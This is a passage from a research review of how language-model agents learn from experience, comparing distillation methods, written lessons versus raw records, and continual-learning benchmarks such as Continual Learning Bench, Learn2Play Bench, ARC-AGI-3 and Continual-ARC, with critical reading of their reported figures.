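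On Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B started at 6.3%. Random texts raised its success rate to 20.2% in context and 26.5% after training, while the best text raised it to 31.4% in context and 38.3% after training. On Sokoban, the best text raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 9.4% to 48.4% before any training, and training added only 5.5 points, to reach 53.9%. The same model reached 21.4% on Sokoban when Dong and colleagues trained it on unselected lessons. The setups are not identical, but the gap suggests that finding a good lesson can matter more than training on it. However, selecting a lesson requires a way to score games, and Dong and colleagues' method is meant for situations without one.

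The training scores of Ye and colleagues are probably somewhat too high, because they saved the model every two steps during 50 steps of training and reported the version with the highest test accuracy. With the best lessons, on-policy training beat off-policy training by 38.3% to 35.2% on Frozen Lake and by 53.9% to 51.6% on Sokoban. On 128 maps, these are leads of four and three games. Dong and colleagues used the final version of the model and averaged over ten seeds, so their smaller gains are more reliable.

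The difference was larger when Ye and colleagues let the teacher change along with the student. The Sokoban score was 18.8%, compared with 53.9% with a frozen teacher, and training sometimes became unstable. Errors that enter the student's weights also enter this kind of teacher, so it is no longer a fixed standard for correcting them.

The gain was smaller in mathematics, where the tests used 1,000 problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.6% with random lesson texts in context, and to 79.7% after training on them. One lesson is that a number leaves the same remainder on division by nine as the sum of its digits, which the model must already have learned. Such a lesson can at most prompt a model to use what it has already learned. Smaller models became less accurate with Qwen3-8B's lessons in context, but more accurate when trained toward a Qwen3-8B teacher that had the lessons.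 The teacher was also a stronger model, so this gain does not come from the lessons alone.

### When the student never makes the right move

On-policy training is weak at teaching an agent something it cannot yet do, because the teacher comments only on text the student has written. If progress in an adventure game depends on opening a trapdoor and the student never tries to open it, the teacher cannot show the student what to do below.

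Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, measured this effect on mathematics problems. They had a model attempt each problem 128 times, grouped the problems by success rate, and trained on 100 problems from each group. On-policy training worked better than off-policy training on problems the model already solved more than 60% of the time. On problems it had failed all 128 times, on-policy training achieved almost nothing. The teacher did much better on those problems with its extra information, and off-policy training passed on a good part of that improvement. The same pattern appeared on 100 similar problems held out of training.

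They then taught models invented facts with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. The models learned answers of all four lengths quickly with off-policy training. With on-policy training, longer answers took longer to learn, because the teacher's help with a later part of an answer became useful only once the student had begun to produce the earlier parts.

The formula for the divergence adds to the problem. It weights each token by the student's own probability, so a move that the student almost never makes has little effect on training. Suppose that in the Frozen Lake example the student gave "right" a probability of 0.99 and "down" 0.01. The student would be further from the teacher, with the divergence rising from 0.58 to 1.54, but it would learn more slowly, because the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the two moves would fall to about an eighth of its earlier value.

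In two text adventure games, *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the improvement from having past records in the context remained after training. On-policy training kept 9.1% of it in one game and 0.4% in the other, while off-policy training kept 96.7% and 98.4%. The weakness of on-policy training may have gone unnoticed in Frozen Lake because that game has only four moves, so a student will often make the right one by accident. In a text adventure, the student has to come up with a particular command.

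### Learning from one step at a time

The usual off-policy approach is to run the teacher through the whole task again and train on its record. Gou and colleagues wanted to avoid this because each new attempt may require a laboratory experiment or a person's time. Their agent first attempts the same task several times with its earlier attempts in its context. The teacher then reads a condensed version of the full record, goes back to each step and writes the decision it would make now. The system never carries out this decision. It moves on to the next recorded step and asks again. The student trains on the decisions without seeing the condensed record:

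$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a'_t\mid h_t)$$

$h_t$ is the recorded history up to step $t$, and $a'_t$ is the teacher's new decision, including its reasoning. $\pi_\theta(a'_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability the student gives to that decision, and the loss is low when this probability is high. Having a language model imagine what would happen next worked less well. In five text games, one step without an imagined response kept an average of 83.8% of the improvement, while two steps with an imagined response between them kept 57.3%.

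| | 749 software tasks (solved) | 6 text games (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Past attempts in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Training on the raw records | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Training on the teacher's decisions | 51.4% | 43.8 |

The agent had already practiced on every task in these results. For the software tasks, Gou and colleagues had also repeated attempts until one succeeded, then saved it, so the teacher had access to a working solution. The table therefore shows repair that no longer needs a memory store. In another experiment, five rounds of play and training on the same six games raised the average score on them from 7.1 to 47.0.

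Gou and colleagues also tested the software agent on 494 tasks it had not practiced. The share it solved on the first attempt rose from 4.62% to 8.84%, less than a tenth of the percentage-point gain on the practiced tasks (5.3% to 51.4%). The gain was almost the same whether the code came from a familiar repository (4.49% to 8.80%) or an unfamiliar one (4.72% to 8.87%). The agent therefore seems more likely to have picked up general habits, such as how to search code or run tests, than to have mainly learned facts about particular repositories, which should have helped it more on the familiar ones.

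The method saves attempts. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm reached 17.7% on the software tasks with 9.6 times as many attempts, and another reached an average of 29.9 on the text games with 57 times as many. These comparisons again use the practiced tasks, where remembering a solution is enough. The method replaces many of the attempts with extra computation. Having the teacher go through each attempt 16 times instead of once raised the share of the improvement that remained from 31.8% to 64.8%, but required nearly three times as many tokens as the original experience.

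### Correcting only the mistake

Hao and colleagues combine the two kinds of distillation. In their method, localized context distillation, the student attempts the task, and the model then looks for the part of the record that needs correcting and writes a hint for it. Using the hint, the teacher continues from the student's steps up to the mistake and rewrites only the faulty part. The student then trains on the rewritten part. It therefore trains on behavior it would not have produced itself, in situations it actually reaches.

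They tested this with Qwen3-8B on WebShop's official test requests and on the 134 ALFWorld tasks in new rooms. These are new tasks in a familiar environment.

| Success rate | WebShop | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.0% | 22.9% |
| On-policy (the method of Ye and colleagues) | 23.4% | 24.4% |
| Off-policy, whole attempts | 43.4% | 18.4% |
| Localized correction | 52.4% | 33.1% |

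On-policy training had little effect in either environment. Off-policy training helped a lot in WebShop but hurt performance in ALFWorld, possibly because a long household task soon takes the student into situations that never occur in the teacher's attempts. The method did worse when Hao and colleagues picked the point of correction at random, replaced the hint with the full raw record, or let the teacher rewrite everything after the mistake.

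In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) also correct single steps, but they check where each correction leads by having the agent continue the task from it. After a failure, or at regular intervals, the agent identifies the step where it went wrong and writes a short lesson. The system resets the environment, replays the earlier actions and lets the agent choose again with the lesson in its context. The agent then continues from the new action. This process can repeat, turning one attempt into a tree of alternatives. In training, the model learns to choose the revised action from the original history, without the lesson. It also trains on successful attempts to keep its existing skills.

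In most of the tests, the agent had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows what the lessons add to that training. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B on test tasks in four familiar environments. "Within 128 attempts" means that at least one of 128 independent attempts succeeded.

| | First attempt: RL only | First attempt: with lessons | Within 128 attempts: RL only | Within 128 attempts: with lessons |
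|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 67.5% | 66.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 67.5% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 27.9% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| Sokoban | 58.2% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 78.4% |

Outside Sokoban, the lessons hardly changed the success rate on the first attempt. They mostly helped the agent solve more tasks at least occasionally, whereas the lessons in the study by Allard and colleagues made success more consistent. The corrections account for only part of the gain. On ScienceWorld, training on the successful attempts alone raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts to 59.3%, and adding the corrections let the agent solve four more of the 150 test tasks.

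Alternating between this method and further reinforcement learning worked better, reaching a first-attempt success rate of 78.7% on Sokoban, compared with 70.7% for the same number of extra reinforcement learning steps alone. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts reflection inside the reinforcement learning loop. A lesson guides a second attempt, and training then reinforces what succeeded so that the agent can later do without the lesson. The reported gains over ordinary reinforcement learning are up to 81% on Sokoban, 27% on Frozen Lake and 11% on HotpotQA.

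Ge and colleagues also tested transfer to different tasks by training models on competition programming problems and evaluating them on MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. Within 128 attempts, the largest Qwen model solved 83.3% of the exercises before training, 81.2% after reinforcement learning and 85.1% after their method. With their method, two other models gained 0 and 1.3 percentage points over their untrained versions. These results suggest that the method avoided the damage that reinforcement learning did, but they don't support Ge and colleagues' broader conclusion that it teaches "fundamental reflective agency". The method also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, so it can't be used to learn from actions that can't be undone, such as sending a customer the wrong email.

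### Starting from expert demonstrations

An agent that fails at nearly everything has few successes to learn from. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with expert demonstrations. At every step of a demonstration, the agent proposes several other actions, and the system carries them out to see what happens. On a shopping site, the expert might choose a blue shirt for $15 and the agent a red one for $30. The demonstrations take the agent to situations it might not reach alone and give it an expert's action to compare with its own.

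The researchers use these outcomes in two ways. In "implicit world modeling", the model first learns to predict what each action leads to, then to imitate the expert. In "self-reflection", the model compares the two outcomes and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, for example that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. Neither method needs a reward, but the second assumes that the expert was right.

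| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation only | With predicted outcomes | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| BFCL, standard tasks | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| BFCL, altered tasks | 6.7% | 7.6% | 8.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from imitating experts. In familiar ALFWorld rooms, imitation raised the model's score from 25.0% to 80.5%, and the agent's own experience added about five more points. That experience made a larger difference in new rooms, where the score fell by 17 points for an agent trained only to imitate, but by fewer than eight for one that had also learned to predict outcomes. It also reduced the need for demonstrations. On WebShop, an agent that also learned from its own experience needed only an eighth of the demonstrations to beat one that imitated all of them.

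The explanations helped only when they were based on observed outcomes. Zhang and colleagues also had the model explain the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives would have led to. Training on those explanations lowered the WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%, while training on explanations based on observed outcomes raised it to 58.2%.

In their "out-of-domain" tests, Zhang and colleagues changed the conditions within each environment but never moved an agent from one environment to another. The new conditions were different rooms in ALFWorld, different question sets in SearchQA, and BFCL tasks in which a function or a piece of information was missing or the context was much longer. On these altered BFCL tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained at most 1.3 points from its own experience.

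## How can a test show that an agent has learned something new?

If an agent's success rate on a series of shopping tasks rises from 40% to 55%, the agent may have learned how the shop works, or the later tasks may have been easier. Its lessons may also have reminded the model of something it already knew, as the rule about dividing by nine probably did in the mathematics tests of Ye and colleagues. If tasks repeat, as the Frozen Lake maps must have, the agent may only be recalling answers. A high score by itself is even weaker evidence of learning, because a strong model can get one with no experience.

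Several benchmarks from 2026 are designed to rule out these explanations. They compare an agent with a copy that forgets everything between tasks, use rules that are unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data, or change the details of a task while keeping its rule.

### Subtracting what the agent could already do

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six sequences of related tasks. Anthropic used the benchmark to compare its models' notes. The task counts below come from Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, also titled *Continual Learning Bench*.

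| Sequence | Tasks | What the agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | How an unfamiliar database names and stores things |
| Software repair | 19 | How a codebase is laid out |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones |
| Clinical studies | 20 | How different studies define and code their variables |
| Poker | 120 | The weaknesses of a fixed opponent |
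| Furniture sales | 12 | How sales grow in each store |

The tasks in each sequence share a hidden structure, and finding it helps the agent with later tasks. The structure is specific to the sequence, so the agent should not already know it from general training. Two or three experts reviewed each sequence to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

In the database sequence, the agent answers questions about product reviews. The names in the database are deliberately obscure, so a column called "vrf", for example, records whether a review is verified. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of the 15 that it doesn't use. Halfway through, the table names and some of the formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

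Some changes in the benchmark leave old knowledge valid. In the radio sequence, new channels become active in stages, but the full set of channels stays fixed. An agent can do well there by adding to its map and never deleting anything, which would be a poor strategy for the database.

Asawa and colleagues calculate the gain on each task $t$ from two runs of the same system, one with its experience and one that starts afresh on every task:

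$$g_t = r_t^{\mathrm{with}} - r_t^{\mathrm{without}}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward. Both runs contain the same task, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The six sequences use different reward scales, and the benchmark therefore divides the average gain by the most that the system could have gained:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\,\mathrm{with}} - \bar r^{\,\mathrm{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,\mathrm{without}}}$$

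If an agent's average score is 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1, the normalized gain is $0.15/0.60 = 0.25$, or a quarter of the possible improvement.

Normalization can make a small difference look large. An agent whose reward rises from 0.90 to 0.94 has a normalized gain of 0.40, but its reward rose by only 0.04. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalized reward, which compares every system with the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without experience. Neither measure shows whether the agent used a particular lesson. Researchers can find that out only by altering the lesson and observing what changes.

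### Keeping everything against keeping notes

The simplest system keeps the full history of earlier tasks in the context. Asawa and colleagues compared it with a notepad the model maintains, ACE's playbook, and Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. They also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The table shows nine of the 12 combinations, with the cost of one run through all six sequences.

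| System and model | Normalized gain | Normalized reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | −0.2% | $13.3 |
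| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.3 |
| Full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15.2 |

Full history with Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. With GPT-5.4, ACE cost more than three times as much as full history and gained less than half as much. The results are more mixed than Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. Mem0 gained as much as full history with GPT-5.4 at the same price, and the notepad did slightly better than full history with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margins of error are also wide, at ±9.1 points for full history with GPT-5.4. It is safer to conclude that spending more on memory did not reliably increase learning.

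The average also hides large differences between sequences. The leading system learned clearly in furniture sales and radio monitoring, and in the database sequence experience kept its reward from falling to zero. In poker, software repair and clinical studies, experience made almost no difference to its results. No system worked out the structure of the clinical studies, although the experts had judged it learnable. The systems seem to have followed accidental correlations instead.

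Asawa and colleagues describe two common mistakes. Agents held on to wrong beliefs formed early, even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. They also relied too heavily on the latest tasks and neglected older experience that was still relevant. These mistakes are hard to fix together because telling an agent to trust recent evidence might weaken its early beliefs but would make it even more likely to ignore the older experience.

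The leaderboard lists the same 12 systems, but its figures differ slightly from the paper's. Full history and Claude Code tie at a gain of 0.241 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ACE has a gain of 0.077. The ranking is out of date because it includes no models newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

### Games with unfamiliar rules

Models already know a lot about databases and software, so it is hard to tell how much of an agent's improvement in these areas comes from new knowledge. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 20 text games with hidden rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. Some of the rules are the reverse of what a player would expect. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. The agent knows its goal and the available actions but has to learn the rest by playing.

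Each agent plays each game in three trials and starts every trial with no memory of the earlier ones. A trial lasts five episodes, or ten for the five hardest games. Li and colleagues scale each score so that 100 is the best score they could prove or estimate for that game. They report the average of each trial's highest score, the mean score over all episodes, and the improvement from the first two or three episodes to the last two or three. The hardest games count three times as much as the others.

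They ran 11 models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with access to files and a command line.

| Player | Peak | Mean | Late minus early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
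| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| All human participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest. Qwen 3.8 Max improved most, but its 1.4-point lead in improvement is smaller than the usual variation between trials.

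An agent's peak score is a poor measure of learning, because the best of five or ten attempts will usually be above the average even if the agent learns nothing. In a separate comparison, a Claude Opus 5 agent that forgot everything between episodes had an average peak score of 53.4 and a mean score of 36.6.

Li and colleagues report that the best humans outperform every agent they tested, but those humans were the students with the highest peak score in each game, out of the 21 to 30 who played it. The agents' peak scores are averages over three trials, with no such selection. The average student scored below ten of the 11 models on both peak and mean, and Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher mean than even the selected students.

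The same selection affects the claim that people recover better from setbacks, because players picked for their high peaks are bound to have set more personal bests than most. After a drop in score, the top three players in each game set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39, compared with 52 out of 238 for agents. The players' action sequences did vary more from one episode to the next than the agents' did, which fits the suggestion that the players explored more.

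The harness made as much difference as the choice of model, so a score on this benchmark reflects both. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Claude Opus 5's rose from 74.5 in OpenCode to 81.8 in Claude Code, at about a quarter of the cost per episode.

### The best method depends on the model

Li and colleagues also held the model fixed and varied how the agent stored its experience. The "full records" method places the complete logs of earlier episodes in the context. EvoTest rewrites the agent's prompt and a small program that tracks the state of the game. AWM (Agent Workflow Memory) extracts reusable procedures only from successful episodes.

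| Method | Kimi K3: peak | Kimi K3: mean | Kimi K3: late minus early | Opus 5: peak | Opus 5: mean | Opus 5: late minus early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | +1.8 | 66.1 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | +14.8 | 64.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | +8.3 | 60.2 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| AWM | 56.1 | 37.0 | +4.8 | 50.7 | 37.8 | +0.7 |
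| No memory | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

The agents without memory did not improve, so the games do not get easier over the episodes. With Kimi K3, full records came first or tied for first on every measure. With Claude Opus 5, full records came third on peak and mean, behind EvoTest and Reflexion. The advantage of full records is therefore less general than the Kimi K3 results suggest, although full records also had the best mean when Li and colleagues averaged over three models.

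Comparing early and late episodes can miss learning that happens quickly. With Kimi K3, EvoTest and full records both averaged 16.1 points above the agent without memory, yet EvoTest improved by only 1.8 points from the early to the late episodes. It may have done most of its learning from the first episode, or its way of playing may have helped from the start. Comparing an agent with a copy that has no memory would catch fast learning, but here the two agents also differ in how they choose actions.

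One EvoTest run shows how a lesson can stop an agent from learning more. In a game about combining gems, Claude Opus 5 tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its prompt later forbade all fusions of higher-value gems, including ones it had never tried. Its score then stayed at 83 out of a possible 791. The full record would still have shown that only one combination had failed. However, Claude Opus 5 drew a similar conclusion in an OpenCode run and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, so the problem isn't limited to methods that rewrite the agent's prompt.

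OpenCode had the highest peak score of any method in the table for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues credit its flexibility, since the model decides when to look back at earlier feedback, do a calculation or check a plan. GPT-5 Mini was an exception, with a peak of 34.0 in OpenCode, compared with 48.7 in the simple setup with no memory and 53.5 with Reflexion. A harness that leaves more decisions to the model may help only if the model is good at making them.

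### Repeating a game or changing it

In half of the games, each episode has new characters, objects or layouts but the same underlying rule. Li and colleagues also ran a version of each of these ten games in which the same situation repeated ten times. The repeated version measures repair, and the changing one measures transfer to new tasks of the same kind. The figures below are learning slopes, the average number of points gained per episode.

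| Agent | Same situation | New situation each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Seven of the nine agents learned more slowly when the situation changed. Claude Sonnet 5 had the steepest learning slope when it could replay the same situation, so a benchmark that only repeated its tasks would have ranked it first. In the changing version, its slope fell by more than half, while Claude Opus 5's fell by only about a seventh. The individual slopes are rough estimates because each game had three trials, and the Qwen figures cover nine of the ten games.

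The logs suggest why some agents carry more of what they learn into later episodes than others. In an office game, the player has to please a new set of bosses in each episode. By the tenth episode, Claude Opus 5 had worked out that the objects on a boss's desk reveal which actions that boss likes, and it scored 137, the maximum. Claude Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67. In another game, where the player chooses dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu even though the menu changed. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and concluded that sourness didn't affect his choice.

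An agent can know a rule and still apply it badly. In a game about assigning haunted rooms, Claude Opus 5 wrote down the relevant taboos correctly, but then assigned rooms one guest at a time until no safe room was left for the last guest. In the next episode, it reserved rooms for the guests who had the fewest options.

### Learning a new game on first contact

In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has a few possible actions, but it isn't told the goal or what the actions do. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The benchmark scores each level by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the agent took, then squaring the result. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 therefore gets 1% for that level.

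The benchmark has 25 public games for demonstration and 110 hidden ones for evaluation. When it launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% on hidden games. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

Much of recent models' success comes from keeping their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on hidden games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% at the "high" reasoning setting. A second harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With this harness, the same model scored 99.9% at the same setting, and at the maximum setting it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The results list omits the harness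 used, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the score from the second harness.

Results on the public games are not comparable with results on the hidden games, because the public games are easier and developers can study them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after similar changes to the harness. Its official score on the hidden games was 7.8%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system with a self-reported score of 100.0% on the public games. The ARC Prize Foundation found that a harness built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

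ARC-AGI-3 shows that current models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game very efficiently. It provides little evidence about whether playing one game helps with another, since its designers deliberately gave the games little in common. It does require transfer between levels of the same game. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that cleared the first level of a game on the theory that it could push boxes. It applied the same theory on the second level and failed, so clearing the first level had not shown that the theory was right.

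### Separating practice from progress

An agent may also do better because an earlier task left something useful behind. If it made a table on Monday and needs it on Tuesday, a copy of the agent with an empty folder will fail for reasons that have little to do with learning. *EvoLink-Bench* includes many tasks that depend on earlier results, and runs each agent under three conditions. A "reset" agent loses its earlier state, a "frozen" one keeps it but cannot update it after a task, and an "evolving" one keeps it and continues to update it. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of new updates. The benchmark also counts retries within a task separately. Across five agent frameworks, retries led to success in only a limited share of failed tasks, and updating the stored state did not necessarily improve later performance.

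*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests frozen copies of an agent at several points during learning. It uses separate tasks for practice, checking progress, and measuring transfer to similar and less similar tasks, and it retests the agent on old tasks to look for forgetting. The practice set contains 80 command-line tasks and questions in mathematics and physics. The less similar tasks are computer science and engineering questions from the same exam as the mathematics and physics questions, so the subject changes more than the kind of work.

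Of three methods tested with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only AHE, which edits the whole harness, improved the agent on the progress check and both transfer tests. ACE produced modest gains in transfer. Some useful versions of an agent got worse with further updates, which a single test at the end would not have shown.

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) compare text-based methods and training on the same scale in *Continual-ARC*. They use grid puzzles from the first ARC benchmark, in which the agent must infer the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The agent meets 25 rules over 200 puzzles. Each rule comes back after a break with a new grid, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. Each wrong answer or worked example uses one point, and failing a puzzle uses the full budget of 16, so the agent never gains by guessing and giving up.

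After these 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and test it on new grids for the 25 familiar rules, and then on 100 puzzles with rules it has never met. They measure the share of the cost that learning saves:

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

$U$ is the average share of the budget that the agent uses, and $U_0$ is the share used by the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle. If the wiped agent uses 40% of its budget and the experienced one 30%, then $S = 0.25$.

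| Learner | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, stored examples | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one saved program per rule | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, own notes with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Storing the worked examples saved more than letting Qwen3.5-9B write its own notes. GLM-5.3 Flash's memory became much more useful when expert guidance told it to write, check and reuse a program for each rule. But the benefit was almost entirely on familiar rules, and the 0.07 difference on new rules is within the margin of error. An agent can therefore get much better at tasks it has seen before without getting better at new ones.

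Only training clearly helped with new rules. Qwen3.5-9B played the puzzles itself, but it learned to imitate what GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model with expert guidance, would have done in the same situations, so it did not learn entirely from its own experience. Part of the improvement came from learning to operate the harness. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simpler setup without tools. After training, it solved 47 to 52 in the harness, more than it had solved in either setup before.

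The stronger model's help does not by itself explain the advantage of training. In another run, GLM-5.3 Flash solved 98% of the practice puzzles and wrote notes and programs for Qwen3.5-9B, with expert guidance for both models. Reading these cut Qwen3.5-9B's cost by 34% on familiar rules but made no measurable difference on new ones. Training on 50 rules instead of 25 raised the saving on new rules from 29% to 40%, and training on 100 rules did not raise it further.

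## Do written lessons work better than the raw record?

Lessons and raw records have opposite strengths. A lesson takes few tokens to read, and its writer can leave out details that belonged to a single episode, such as which desk the lamp was on. Raw records are much longer. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) report in *Meta-Harness* that testing one version of a harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs. An agent reading raw records also has to work out which steps mattered.

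On the other hand, a raw record is complete, and a later reader can interpret it differently. A lesson preserves only the agent's interpretation at the time of writing, which may be early in its learning. For example, the agent that banned all fusions of valuable gems did so after one failure.

Both arguments assume that what an agent reads affects what it does.

### Damaging the experience

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the ExpeL team) tested whether an agent's behavior depends on the content of its experience, which they call being faithful to that experience. They damaged the records or the lessons just before the agent read them and measured how far its success rate fell.

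| Damage | Raw records | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied | Introductory line kept, content deleted | Introductory line kept, content deleted |
| Shuffled | Steps put in random order | Not used |
| Corrupted | Not used | Some words replaced with error markers |
| Irrelevant | Record from an unrelated task | General remarks, for example about art |
| Filler | Not used | Meaningless symbols |

They also ran agents with the whole block of records or lessons removed, including the introductory line.

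Zhao and colleagues tested four systems, using 13 models and nine benchmarks in total. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which updates its memory after every task, give the agent both records and lessons. ReasoningBank gives it only lessons. G-Memory gives a team of agents lessons, records collected in advance and records from the team's own work. Only three of the benchmarks, ALFWorld, WebShop and WebArena, involve a simulated household or website. The other six consist of questions and mathematics problems.

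In most tasks, damaging the records lowered performance sharply, while damaging the lessons had little effect. On ALFWorld, G-Memory with Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time. Replacing the records collected in advance with irrelevant ones reduced this to 47.8%, but replacing the lessons with filler reduced it only to 77.6%, or one fewer task out of 134. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the team's own records lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. Damaging the lessons also had little effect in ExpeL, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53% of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly with intact lessons and between 47% and 56% with damaged ones.

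The contrast is large partly because the records and the lessons were damaged in different ways. In one irrelevant record that Zhao and colleagues print, the question is where a singer's father was born, but the searches are for two mathematicians and the answer is "yes". An agent that imitates this example will fail. The irrelevant lesson, that art expresses human creativity and emotion, is easy to ignore. Emptying is a fairer test because it removes the content without adding anything misleading. When Zhao and colleagues emptied the team's own records, the success rate with Qwen3-235B fell by 6.8 points, far less than the 30.6 points lost to irrelevant records. The 30.6-point loss also came from damaging records collected in advance, so it is weak evidence about how well agents learn from their own experience.

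The corrupted lessons are also a weak test, because they can still contain usable advice. In the printed example, error markers replace a few words, but an agent could still read the advice to look up an exact name when search results conflict, and could succeed by following it.

### When meaningless text works as well as a lesson

ReasoningBank is the clearest test of whether agents use lessons, because its agent has no records to rely on instead. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on all four WebArena sites they tested. But when the lessons were corrupted, irrelevant or replaced with symbols, the rate barely fell and sometimes rose slightly. Damaged lessons also had small or inconsistent effects with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen models.

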